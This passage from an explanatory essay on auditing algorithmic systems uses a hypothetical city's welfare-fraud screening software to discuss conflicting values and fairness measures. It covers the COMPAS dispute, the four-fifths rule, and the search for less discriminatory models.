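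This last condition goes beyond the trade-off criterion of Mökander and colleagues, because it rules out an unacceptable choice even if the choice is well documented. But the rule includes no test of what is acceptable. The auditor can easily check whether the council recorded its decision on the bank records and who answers for it. To conclude that the council should have stopped, she would have to judge whether sparing 150 people a six-week wait justifies searching 10,000 accounts. The words "in that form" also leave the council other options, such as reading only the bank records of applicants whom the current software had already flagged.

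The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. According to Ragnedda and Ruiu, NIST asks organisations using the framework to document a system's intended purposes, consult relevant outsiders and decide explicitly whether to go ahead. NIST recognises that characteristics such as privacy and accuracy can conflict, and expects organisations to resolve such conflicts openly and according to the context. It does not rank the characteristics.

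ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI. The organisation sets its own policy and objectives, then has to show that it assesses risks and impacts and acts on the results. Related standards give guidance on impact assessments and set requirements for the bodies that issue certificates. A certificate is evidence of orderly management but little evidence of how the organisation balances values, because a city could earn one whether it reads everyone's bank records or refuses to.

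Outside standards can also be too weak. Mökander and colleagues warn that companies may withhold what they know from regulators and use that advantage to obtain weaker standards. This matters more where a standard has legal force. Under the AI Act, a company that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, as the Council of the EU notes. The committees that write these standards may therefore decide questions that legislators left open, such as how many errors are tolerable.

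### The values of the people affected

The people a system affects live with its errors and may know of harms that no published standard mentions, as the families in the child welfare workshops did. Ragnedda and Ruiu want affected communities to have a say in a system's objectives before deployment and a way to report harm afterwards. They point out that the EU's rights assessment only encourages these communities' participation "where appropriate". Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, propose a rotating panel of stakeholders from different disciplines to investigate the effects of algorithmic decisions.

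It is less clear who belongs on such a panel. The city's software affects the 900 honest applicants it flags, the 8,100 it doesn't flag, and residents who depend on other services the city could fund with the savings. It may also affect people who qualify for support but don't apply because they fear an investigation. These groups are likely to want different things. General surveys are a poor substitute for asking them, since Carroll and colleagues found that rankings vary with the setting and the country.

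Asking affected people has risks too. The 8,500 applicants whom the software doesn't flag could outvote the 1,500 it does, and approve long delays that mostly affect the flagged group. An organised group could push its own concern to the top of the list, a problem that Mökander and colleagues call "random agenda selection". People may also come to accept what they are used to, so applicants who have always waited six weeks might not think to ask for a limit of two. Their answers are good evidence of what a standard has missed, but an auditor who treated the majority view as final could approve the mistreatment of a minority.

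### Using more than one standard

The auditor can combine these sources without giving them equal authority. Software that breaks the law fails the audit even if it complies with the charter. Within the law, the auditor can hold the software to the charter, because it records what the council has publicly promised, which may well be more than the law requires. Outside standards and applicants' views are most useful for checking the charter itself.

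That check can be simple. Mökander and colleagues report that published guidelines broadly converge on five principles: doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy, justice and explicability, which roughly means that people can understand how a system works and who is responsible for it. The second city's charter arguably covers part of the first principle and none of the others. The city's auditor could report that the system conforms to the charter and, as a separate finding, that the charter omits four widely accepted principles. She would not have to invent a standard of her own to do this.

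The standard should also specify what the auditor will compare the system with. In their follow-up article, Mökander and colleagues warn that people may hold software to a higher standard than the available alternatives and reject a system that does better than human decision-makers. Suppose caseworkers choosing files by hand would delay 1,400 honest applicants to find the same 600 faulty applications. The software's 900 delays would still harm those applicants, but abandoning the software would harm more people. If the caseworkers would delay only 500, the council would have a good reason to go back to them.

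## Turning values into criteria: the case of fairness

The charter calls for equal treatment, but the auditor can't tell from a table of flagged applications alone whether the city provides it. Someone first has to decide what counts as unequal treatment and which numbers would show it. This choice matters a lot for fairness, because researchers have proved that a system usually can't satisfy several natural measures of it at once.

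### From a value to a number

The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) divides the work into four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables. A value is a general concern, such as justice. Criteria define when a system fulfils or violates the value. An auditor usually can't observe directly whether a system meets a criterion, so she needs indicators, which are signs she can monitor. Observables are the figures or graded answers that show how far the system satisfies each indicator. (The group's "criterion" is looser than an auditor's, since nobody can test it until the indicator and observable are in place.)

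The group stresses that no level follows logically from the one above, so people have to argue for their choices at each level. It gives the example of a lake that should have good water quality. Low phosphate suits people who drink the water better than it suits the fish, so residents and fishers will judge the same measurement differently, however accurate it is.

The charter's "equal treatment" could pass through the four levels like this:

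| Level | In the city | What this step leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Equal treatment | |
| Criterion | The software should not wrongly delay honest applicants more often in one district than in another | Whether it uses country of birth; how investigators behave towards people |
| Indicator | The share of honest applicants flagged in each district | How much a six-week wait hurts someone with no savings |
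| Observable | Those shares, estimated from a random sample of fully investigated files | Faults that investigators miss; people too afraid to apply |

The step from value to criterion loses the most here because it discards whole interpretations. The second row already excludes the view of the councillor who took equal treatment to mean ignoring country of birth. The later losses look more technical but could matter just as much to an applicant who is about to lose her flat. An auditor can't avoid such losses, but she can record them so that readers know which questions a good result doesn't settle.

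Most of the AI Ethics Impact Group's sample indicators for justice concern what the auditee did. They include whether anyone has analysed the training data for bias or considered self-reinforcing processes, and regular reviews score higher than a single review. The city could score well on nearly all of these indicators and still delay far more honest people in one district than in another. The group knows that checking only processes invites "fig leaf behaviour", so it also includes requirements for the system itself.

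To get the top mark for training data, a system must ensure both demographic parity and equality of odds. Demographic parity means that the software flags the same share of each group. Equality of odds means that it flags the same share of each group's faulty applications and the same share of each group's honest ones. If the groups have different shares of faulty applications, no useful system can do both. The group calls its tables work in progress, and the mistake is easy to make because each requirement sounds reasonable by itself.

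### Two districts and one equation

Consider 1,000 applicants from the city's harbour district and 1,000 from its hill district:

| | Harbour | Hill |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty applications | 200 | 100 |
| Honest applicants | 800 | 900 |
| Flagged applications | 240 | 120 |
| Flagged and faulty | 120 | 60 |
| Flagged but honest | 120 | 60 |

The base rate, the share of a group's applications that are faulty, is 20% in the harbour and 10% on the hill. Precision, the share of flagged applications that are faulty, is 50% in both districts. The detection rate, the share of faulty applications that the software flags, is 60% in both. But the false positive rate, the share of honest applicants whom the software flags, is 15% in the harbour (120 of 800) and 6.7% on the hill (60 of 900).

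The vendor can truthfully say that, in both districts, a flag is equally reliable and the software finds faulty applications equally well. But a harbour resident would also be right to reply that an honest person in her district is more than twice as likely to wait six weeks for rent money.

No programming error is needed to produce this gap. The software finds 60% of the harbour's 200 faulty applications, which is 120. At a precision of 50%, those 120 must come with 120 false alarms. Those false alarms fall on 800 honest applicants, which gives 15%. On the hill, the same steps give 60 false alarms among 900 honest applicants. Written generally:

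**false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × detection rate**

For the harbour, this is 0.25 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.15, and for the hill, 0.111 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.067. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the equation and drew the consequence. If two groups have different base rates but the same precision, they can't also have both the same false positive rate and the same detection rate. (The exception is a system that makes no false alarms or finds nothing.)

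At least one measure therefore has to differ between the districts, but the city has some choice about which. If it requires a false positive rate of 6.7% in the harbour too and keeps precision at 50%, the harbour's detection rate has to fall to 0.067 ÷ 0.25, or about 27%. The software would then find 53 of the 200 faulty applications there instead of 120. The city could instead keep detection at 60% and equalise the false positive rates at 6.7%, but precision in the harbour would have to rise to 69%.

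Chouldechova suggests that letting precision differ may sometimes be the best option, and that separate thresholds for the two groups can help. They helped in her data because the group with more false alarms also had fewer missed cases, so a higher threshold for that group brought both rates closer to the other group's. In the city, detection is already equal, so a higher threshold in the harbour would spare honest people there but miss more faulty applications than elsewhere. To reach 69% precision without losing detection, the city would need better information about harbour applicants. Their bank records might provide it, but using them would bring back the conflict with privacy.

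Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores before anyone sets a threshold. It involves three conditions. Scores should be calibrated within each group, so that about 30% of the applications scored at 0.3 turn out to be faulty. The average score of faulty applications should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of honest ones.

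Arithmetic shows why these conditions conflict. If the scores are calibrated, each district's 1,000 scores must add up to its number of faulty applications, which is 200 in the harbour and 100 on the hill. Suppose faulty applications score 0.6 on average in both districts. In the harbour, they account for 120 of the 200 points, which leaves 80 points for 800 honest applicants, an average of 0.1. On the hill, they account for 60 of the 100 points, which leaves 40 points for 900 honest applicants, an average of 0.044. Both pairs of averages can match only if the base rates are equal or if the software predicts perfectly, giving every faulty application a 1 and every honest one a 0.

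Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a system can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. The size of the conflict in practice depends on the system. The result applies to any method of assigning scores, so the city would still face the conflict if it handed the work back to caseworkers.

The top mark for training data has a similar arithmetical problem. If the software had a detection rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 15% in both districts, it would flag 24% of applicants in the harbour and 19.5% on the hill. When base rates differ but the software has the same detection and false positive rates in both districts, the shares match only if it flags honest and faulty applications at the same rate, so software that picked files at random would meet the requirement.

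### The COMPAS dispute

The mathematics grew out of a public argument about COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016, ProPublica journalists analysed its scores in Broward County, Florida, and found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have been labelled high risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the tool had equal precision for both groups. Other researchers showed that its scores were calibrated.

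Both sides' figures were correct. Chouldechova reanalysed the records of 6,150 defendants and found that the recorded reoffending rate over two years was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. Because these rates differed, equal precision for both groups meant that their false positive rates, their false negative rates or both had to differ. To lower the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for White defendants at the same precision, COMPAS would have had to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended.

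This explains why there had to be a gap, but it does not show that courts should tolerate it. The base rates may also be wrong. Chouldechova points out that the data do not capture every new offence, since police in the United States cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders in one group more often, that will distort every measure that depends on who actually reoffended. The city has the same problem if its investigators used to look harder at the harbour. The 20% base rate and the software's apparent precision might then partly reflect their past attention.

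### Which measures does fairness require?

The proofs show that some measures conflict, but not that fairness requires all of them. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that most of these measures are not requirements of fairness.

Hedden's argument uses people in two rooms, each holding a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. In room A, 12 people have coins with a 75% chance and 8 have coins with a 12.5% chance. In room B, 10 people have coins with a 60% chance and 10 have coins with a 40% chance. A predictor reads each label and predicts heads whenever the chance is above half. It ignores which room a person is in, treats all labels alike and makes the best predictions anyone could make. Hedden concludes that the predictor is perfectly fair.

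In Hedden's example, ten coins land heads and ten land tails in each room on average, so the base rates are equal. But the predictor wrongly predicts heads for three of the ten tails in room A and four in room B. It misses one of the ten heads in room A and four in room B. Its precision is 75% in room A and 60% in room B. Of the measures discussed here, the predictor satisfies only calibration. If a perfectly fair predictor can fail a measure, satisfying that measure isn't necessary for fairness. Hedden allows that calibration may be necessary, and that an institution can use a fair prediction unfairly.

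The obvious objection is that benefit applicants have no labels. Eleonora Viganò and colleagues develop a version of this objection in *People Are Not Coins* (2022). They argue that a prediction based only on data about one person differs morally from one based on data about other people who resemble her. The city's software makes the second kind of prediction. It may flag an honest applicant with irregular wages because other people with irregular wages filed faulty applications, and it seems reasonable for her to ask how the resulting errors are distributed across groups.

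The objection limits what the coin example can prove, but Hedden's main point survives in a weaker form. A measure can be good evidence of unfairness without being part of what fairness means. Suppose the city kept careful records for the hill and poor ones for the harbour, so that its predictions for the harbour were worse. That would be unfair, and unequal error rates would help an auditor discover it. But the unfairness would lie in the neglected records, and adjusting the threshold until the rates matched would not fix the records.

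The legal scholar Deborah Hellman defends error comparisons on roughly this basis in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She argues that equal precision bears on what an official should believe about a person with a given score, whereas fairness usually concerns how the official should act. Anyone who sets a threshold has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid a missed case. Hellman therefore looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives. If the ratio is higher for one group, the institution may be giving less weight to the burdens on that group's members. She treats such a difference as grounds for suspicion that further facts could remove.

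In the city, this test surprisingly gives the same ratio, 1.5, for the harbour and the hill. The software makes 120 false alarms and misses 80 faulty applications in the harbour, and makes 60 false alarms and misses 40 on the hill. In both places, the city therefore accepts three delayed honest applicants for every two faulty applications it misses. But an auditor who divided the error rates instead of the numbers of people would get 15% ÷ 40%, or 0.38, for the harbour and 6.7% ÷ 40%, or 0.17, for the hill. Using the numbers of people seems closer to Hellman's reasoning about how an institution balances two errors, while using the rates is closer to the harbour resident's complaint, which concerns her own chance of a wrongful delay.

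Hellman's separation of belief from action also fits the city badly, because the software's flag stops an applicant's payment without a separate decision to act. Unequal error ratios can occur even without unfair treatment. In Hedden's rooms, the ratio is 3 to 1 in room A and 4 to 4 in room B, although the predictor uses one threshold and favours neither room. An auditor who finds such a difference should check whether the thresholds and data quality are the same for both groups before she reports unfair treatment.

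In *Reconciling Algorithmic Fairness Criteria* (2023), Fabian Beigang tries to remove the conflict between equal precision and equal error rates. He argues that the usual comparisons mix the effect of belonging to a group with the effects of other differences between the groups. He proposes matching, a technique from causal inference in which the auditor compares members of the two groups who are alike in the relevant respects. Both criteria can then hold at the same time.

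Suppose that 800 harbour applicants and 400 hill applicants have irregular wages. In both districts, a quarter of their applications are faulty, and the software flags 60% of the faulty ones and 20% of the honest ones. Suppose also, for simplicity, that people with steady wages file no faulty applications and receive no flags. These assumptions produce exactly the totals in the table of districts. But an honest applicant with irregular wages has a 20% chance of a flag in either district, and precision and detection are equal too. The gap between 15% and 6.7% comes entirely from the larger number of people with irregular wages in the harbour.

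That clears the software only if irregular wages are a legitimate reason to investigate someone. One of the councillors objected to using them because recent arrivals are more likely to have irregular wages. If the auditor matches applicants on wages, she has rejected his objection before she calculates anything. If she matches on too little, the original conflict returns, and if she matches on everything the software uses, almost any software will appear to treat like cases alike. Matching also doesn't help the 120 honest people in the harbour who are waiting for their money.

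Adjusting for other differences between defendants doesn't always remove the racial gap in risk labels. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Chouldechova found that the odds of a high-risk COMPAS label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. After she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high. A critic could add that prior offences partly reflect how heavily police patrol a neighbourhood, so the adjusted figure may understate the problem.

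These arguments help the auditor choose a measure, though none of them gives her a single correct one. If she is worried that investigators can't trust flags in one district, she should compare precision. If she is worried that honest people in one district bear more of the burden, she should compare false positive rates, and then find out what explains any gap. She should ask the council which of these worries the charter is meant to address, and record the answer before she sees the results. Amsterdam faced a similar choice when it built its own welfare screening system.

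### Framing and pooling

Even after an auditor has chosen a measure, she can get different verdicts from the same data. One example is the four-fifths rule, which US regulators have used to look for discrimination in hiring. An auditor divides a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. A result below 0.8 suggests adverse impact, provided the difference is too large to be due to chance.

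Selection benefits a job applicant, but the city's software selects people for investigation. If the auditor treats being left alone as the favourable outcome, she compares the 76% of harbour applicants who are left alone with the 88% on the hill. The ratio is 0.86, and the software passes. If she compares the flagging rates for the same 2,000 people, 12% on the hill and 24% in the harbour, the ratio is 0.50, and the software fails badly because harbour applicants are twice as likely to face investigation.

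The rule was made for favourable outcomes, so the passing result follows it more literally. But comparing favourable outcomes is a weak test when the bad outcome is rare. If the software flagged 1% of applicants on the hill and 19% in the harbour, the ratio of the shares not flagged would be 0.82, and the city would still pass. An auditor should therefore publish the rates and choose which ratio to use before seeing the data. Neither ratio accounts for how many applications are faulty, so a low ratio doesn't show that the software made more mistakes about people in the harbour.

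The rule has also lost much of its official support. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines containing it rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main US law against employment discrimination. That opinion does not have the force of law, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). But in December, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the vote was 2-1 and that employers can still be liable under Title VII for practices with a disparate impact. An auditor can still use 0.8 as a warning sign but now has more reason to explain the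 choice.

An auditor's choice of which data to pool can matter as much as the ratio she calculates. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people submitted to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used software from one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks, and a model for each position recommended or rejected them based on how they played.

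Across all positions together, the software recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio is 0.90, so the vendor passes the four-fifths rule comfortably. (The framing hardly matters here, because the rates are close to one half. Comparing rejections gives 0.88.)

Bommasani and colleagues then applied the rule to each position separately. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data, and against Asian applicants in 5.3%. These positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.74% of those from Asian applicants. If the software had recommended both groups in these positions at the rate of the most-selected group, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward.

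Pooling can hide this because a preference for a group in one job offsets a preference against it in another. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The average could look fine, but that wouldn't help a Black applicant who wanted to work in finance. The article, the researchers' summary of their study, also reports shares of applications as shares of people. It says that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants applied to the affected positions, but the study's figures for people are 30.7% and 18.5%.

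Only 40% of applicants reported their race, and Bommasani and colleagues could test only positions where at least 30 did, so they expect that they missed some adverse impact. They also ran hundreds of tests, some of which would have shown a disparity by chance. Correcting for this lowered the share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%. The study did not measure whether the games predict success at work, so it can't show how many of the rejected applicants would have done the job well. It also didn't compare the software with human recruiters screening the same people, although Stanford HAI presents the study as showing that such tools "increase racial bias".

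Still, position-by-position analysis is better for an audit. People apply for particular jobs, and the four-fifths rule was designed to find discrimination by a single employer. The city's auditor should likewise check each type of benefit separately, because the software might flag too many harbour applicants for one benefit and too many hill applicants for another. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors measure adverse impact per position, and note that the official guidance on New York City's hiring-audit law does not address the difference.

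## Finding the conflicts and testing whether they are real

An auditor can find the conflict between fairness measures through arithmetic alone. Conflicts between different values are harder to find because most appear only when the city takes a particular action. Privacy and equal treatment, for instance, do not conflict until the city starts recording applicants' ethnic origin to test its software for bias.

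The charter's five values make ten pairs. For each pair, the auditor can ask which measure, already in use or under discussion, would serve one value and harm the other. The training described in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) teaches engineers and reviewers to work in roughly this way. Participants choose concrete measures for each ethical requirement, then check whether any measure undercuts another requirement. Audit logs, for example, help hold people accountable but create privacy risks. If a measure does serious damage, participants look for a substitute, or for a measure that supports several requirements at once, and defend a trade-off only where the tension remains. Auditors should set aside time to discuss tensions, unlike the three-hour training sessions, in which groups discuss them only "if time remains".

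Four of the city's ten pairs might look like this:

| Pair of values | Measure that helps one and harms the other | What the auditor should try |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faulty applications, sparing honest applicants | Lowering the threshold for a flag | A better model |
| Equal treatment, privacy | Recording ethnic origin to test for bias | A more precise privacy rule |
| Reasons, privacy | Explaining a flag by showing similar past cases | An explanation that uses only the applicant's own file |
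| Sparing honest applicants, privacy | Reading everyone's bank records | A less intrusive design |

### Two maps of possible conflicts

An auditor working without a list of known conflicts will probably overlook something, and researchers have published lists that can help. *Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023) lists ten interactions between accuracy, robustness, fairness, privacy, explainability and transparency, drawn from the technical literature, though not all ten are conflicts. For example, training a system to resist deliberate attacks tends to raise accuracy when there is little training data and lower it when there is plenty. Differential privacy, which adds noise so that nobody can pick out an individual's data, usually reduces overall accuracy only slightly but can reduce it much more for minorities, so protecting privacy may also damage fairness.

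The catalogue reflects what researchers had chosen to study. Sanderson and colleagues included only aspects whose interactions the literature covered, and left out accountability partly because it is hard to quantify. The catalogue covers 11 of the 15 possible pairs among its six aspects, and one of the missing pairs is privacy and explainability.

Its broad categories can also hide a conflict. In its simplest form, accuracy is the share of all cases that a system classifies correctly. The city's software classifies 8,700 of 10,000 applications correctly, or 87%. Software that flagged nobody would score 90%, because it would be right about all 9,000 honest applicants, but it would find no faulty applications. The conflict between the first two values in the charter is therefore within the single category "accuracy", and a search for conflicts between pairs of categories would miss it.

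Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, arranged eleven values in a circle. They took the values mainly from a review of AI principles and borrowed the layout from Schwartz's theory of basic human values, where neighbouring values share a motivation and opposite values conflict. One axis runs from conservation (privacy, security and performance) to openness (transparency and explainability). The other runs from universalism (the public interest, fairness and non-discrimination) to individual empowerment (contestability, human control and human agency).

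The circle does show the pair that the catalogue lacks, explanation and privacy. In an example about life insurance, some methods explain a refusal by comparing the applicant with people in the training data, which could expose those people's medical details. But the city's dispute over bank records is between privacy and performance, which are on the same side of the circle, so an auditor who looked only for conflicts between values on opposite sides would miss the charter's hardest one. Yurrita and colleagues do not claim that their values are universal, and they write that the framework's validity is still to be tested.

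### Making a value more precise

After finding a possible conflict, the auditor can ask whether stating the values more clearly would remove it. The philosopher Henry Richardson described a method for this in *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems* (1990). To specify a norm is to add details about who must do what, when and by what means. Anyone who follows the narrower norm must still be following the original, and the added details must be relevant to the original's purpose. According to *Principlism uncodifiability and the problem of specification*, bioethicists widely adopted the method because abstract principles left too much open, and because neither deducing answers from them nor balancing them against each other seemed adequate.

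Suppose the charter's privacy value seems to forbid recording ethnic origin, which the city needs for its bias test. The council could specify the value more narrowly as "no official who handles claims may learn an applicant's ethnic origin" and let a separate statistics office hold the data, within legal limits. If the original value was meant to stop officials from using sensitive facts against claimants, the narrower rule still serves that purpose. It removes most of the conflict, though the auditor should report that some risk of a leak remains.

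Suppose the council specifies "spare honest applicants" as "flag no more than one honest applicant in ten". This is precise and easy to test, but the current software already passes, because it flags 900 of 9,000 honest applicants. The council has resolved the conflict only through its choice of wording, and the same 900 people still wait six weeks for their money.

The auditor can tell these cases apart by listing the people whom the original norm protected and the new one doesn't, and asking what happens to them. In the first case they face a small risk of exposure, while in the second they lose what the value was meant to secure. One in ten may still be a reasonable limit, but the council would have to defend it as a trade-off. It should also record its reasoning, since a bare rule gives little guidance when someone challenges it.

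The second example suggests that specification sometimes only moves the balancing to an earlier meeting, rather than replacing it as Richardson hoped. *Specifying Specification* (Paulo, 2016) examines how stable the connection is between a norm and its specified version, which the auditor also needs to know. Defenders of the uncodifiability thesis, the view that no set of rules can fully capture how moral conclusions depend on the facts, would say that the council's wording will eventually fail to fit some application.

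### Looking for a better option

A conflict may also disappear because someone finds a better design. The auditor needs to compare designs without yet ranking the values, and can do this by identifying which designs are undominated. A design is undominated if no other available design does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one.

Suppose the vendor retrains the software on the same data from a different random starting point, and also tries a design that reads bank records only for applicants whom the retrained software has flagged:

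| Option | Faulty applications found | Honest applicants delayed | Accounts read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers choose files by hand | 600 | 1,400 | 0 |
| Current software | 600 | 900 | 0 |
| Retrained software | 600 | 850 | 0 |
| Retrained software, then bank records of those flagged | 570 | 450 | 1,450 |
| Bank records of all applicants | 750 | 750 | 10,000 |

The retrained software dominates the first two options because it finds as many faulty applications, reads no accounts and delays fewer people. By these criteria, the city has no reason to keep what it has. Each of the last three options is better than the others in some respect, so the conflict between them is real and the council has to weigh them, unless someone finds a sixth option that resolves it.

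The test doesn't rule out extreme options. Software that flagged nobody would be undominated, because nothing else delays so few people, and so would the second city's policy of investigating everyone, because nothing else finds all 1,000 faulty applications. A dominated option can also become undominated when the auditor adds a criterion. If caseworkers gave applicants much better reasons, choosing files by hand would have an advantage that the table doesn't show.

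With real data, an apparent improvement may be due to chance. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops a statistical test for this. It counts an alternative as less discriminatory if it is no less accurate for either of two groups, no less fair, and strictly better in one of these respects. The "selective labels" in the title are outcomes that an institution, like the city here, observes only for the people it selected.

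*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows how easily someone could fake an improvement. A rule could memorise which past applications were faulty and flag the same share of each group among new ones. It would score perfectly for accuracy on the old files and for equal flagging on the new ones, but it would not help find faulty applications next year. The auditor should therefore compare versions on files not used to build or choose them.

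### How often fairness costs accuracy

Designers often tell auditors that a fairer system would be less accurate. Sanderson and colleagues reported that, according to recent literature, fairness provisions "never" improve accuracy and typically reduce it. Other evidence shows that they can improve accuracy and casts doubt on whether they typically reduce it.

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) studied several public programmes that had to choose whom to help with limited resources. Making the models fairer reduced their accuracy only negligibly in practice, across policy areas, periods, amounts of resources and sizes of the protected group. The city also has to ration a limited resource, its investigators' time, but it is selecting people for a burden rather than a benefit.

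In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and Drushchak (2023) revisited the proofs that several fairness measures cannot all be equal across groups, and showed that many models can satisfy seemingly incompatible measures if a practitioner accepts small differences instead of exact equality. Suppose the city raises the harbour threshold and lowers the hill threshold, so that precision is 53% in the harbour and 47% on the hill, and the detection rates are 57% and 63%. The false positive rates are then 12.6% and 7.9%, compared with 15% and 6.7% before. No measure now differs by more than six percentage points between the districts. An honest harbour resident is still 1.6 times as likely to be flagged as an honest hill resident, so whether the result is fair depends on whether a six-point difference is tolerable.

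More recent work grew out of US discrimination law. A firm can defend a practice that disadvantages a protected group by showing that it serves a legitimate business need. The plaintiff can answer with a less discriminatory alternative, a practice that would serve the need equally well with a smaller gap between groups. Researchers can often find such alternatives because many models can be equally accurate overall but make different decisions about particular people, a property called model multiplicity.

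Laufer and colleagues calculated when a trade-off between usefulness and equal flagging rates is unavoidable. They measure usefulness as the detection rate minus the false positive rate, which can be given a weight of one for simplicity. Perfect software would score 1 in the two districts and flag 200 applicants in the harbour and 100 on the hill. Equalising the flagging rates with the smallest loss in score would mean flagging another 100 people on the hill, all honest, which is 5.9% of the 1,700 honest applicants in both districts. The score would fall to 0.94. Their theorem implies that for any software scoring 0.94 or less, an equally useful rule exists that flags both districts at the same rate. The city's software scores only 0.49 (60% minus 10.6%), so the difference in its flagging rates is not a mathematical necessity. But the theorem covers every conceivable rule, including ones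 that nobody could build without already knowing which applications are faulty.

To see what a simple search can find, Laufer and colleagues trained 10,000 variants for each of several kinds of model, by resampling the training data or changing the random seed. They drew up to 100 variants at a time, chose the one with the smallest gap between groups on one set of data, and measured it on another, repeating this 2,000 times. On the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, the average changes were as follows:

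| Model and search method | Change in gap between groups | Change in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, resampled data | −4.5 points | −1.1 points (not statistically significant) |
| Logistic regression, resampled data | −1.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Random forest, new seeds | −0.6 points | +1.3 points |
| Random forest, resampled data | −1.0 points | +1.2 points |

The random forests became both fairer and more useful, which shows that the two can improve together, but the logistic regression became less useful as its gap narrowed. These comparisons are with the average variant, so a firm that would otherwise have deployed the most accurate of its 100 variants might still lose something by switching. On a smaller dataset about German borrowers, where the gap was already tiny, the search did not significantly reduce it.

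A firm can always train one more model, so it needs to know when to stop. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping when the expected improvement is worth less than the cost of training another model. If training a model costs the city €500 and the council would pay €10,000 to narrow the gap by one percentage point, the city should stop once it expects another model to narrow the gap by less than 0.05 points. The paper's method gives an upper limit on that expected gain, which holds with high probability and which the city could show to an auditor. In the paper's tests on credit and housing data, each new model after about the 60th brought an improvement of only hundredths of a percent. The guarantee applies to one fixed training procedure, and somebody still has to decide how much narrowing the gap is worth.

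Better options may lie outside that procedure. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) notes that most searches stay within one family of models and recommends comparing families first. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, cites work that improved both fairness and accuracy by collecting more data or correcting for bias in existing data. The city might gain more from a random sample of fully investigated harbour files than from another 100 random seeds.

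US lenders have the longest experience of looking for such alternatives. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors. Every interviewee at a regulated lender described a dedicated fair lending unit, but lenders differed widely in how they searched for fairer models. Black and colleagues recruited partly through their own professional networks, so the sample may favour people who take the work seriously. They credit regular inspections for much of the lenders' effort. They also note that the federal consumer finance regulator has since removed disparate impact from its lending rules, although courts have consistently read the underlying statute to cover it.

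*Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) describes three thresholds in use for deciding whether a less accurate alternative still counts as equally good: it loses no more than one or two percentage points, its accuracy falls within the current model's confidence interval, or it still beats an earlier system. These thresholds can give different results. On 10,000 test files, the confidence interval around the city's 87% accuracy is about 0.7 points either way, so a fairer version with 85.5% accuracy would pass a two-point limit but fail the confidence interval test. With only 500 test files, the interval would be about 3 points either way, and the same version would pass both. A careless audit that tested too few files would therefore make the confidence interval test more lenient.

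*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that when a model such as COMPAS has unequal effects, a less discriminatory model that performs equally well almost always exists. The German credit result is a reason for caution about "almost always", and even when such a model exists, it may be hard to find. Still, an auditee that has never searched for one has little basis for claiming that fairness would reduce accuracy. The auditor can ask how many versions the auditee tried, what kinds they were, and what data it used to compare them.

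### Priorities that nobody wrote down

The city's risk score has a threshold that the auditor can read and the council can change. A system built on a language model may have been trained on written principles, but it contains no table of how much weight each one gets, so auditors have to infer its priorities from what it does when two values conflict.

Suppose the city let a language model read whole applications and choose which to investigate. The auditor could write test files with stronger and weaker signs of a fault and note where the model begins to flag them. If it begins flagging files when one in three like them would be faulty, then at that threshold it causes two needless delays for each faulty application it finds, a weighting nobody at the city chose. She would need to repeat the test with differently worded instructions, because the wording may affect the result.

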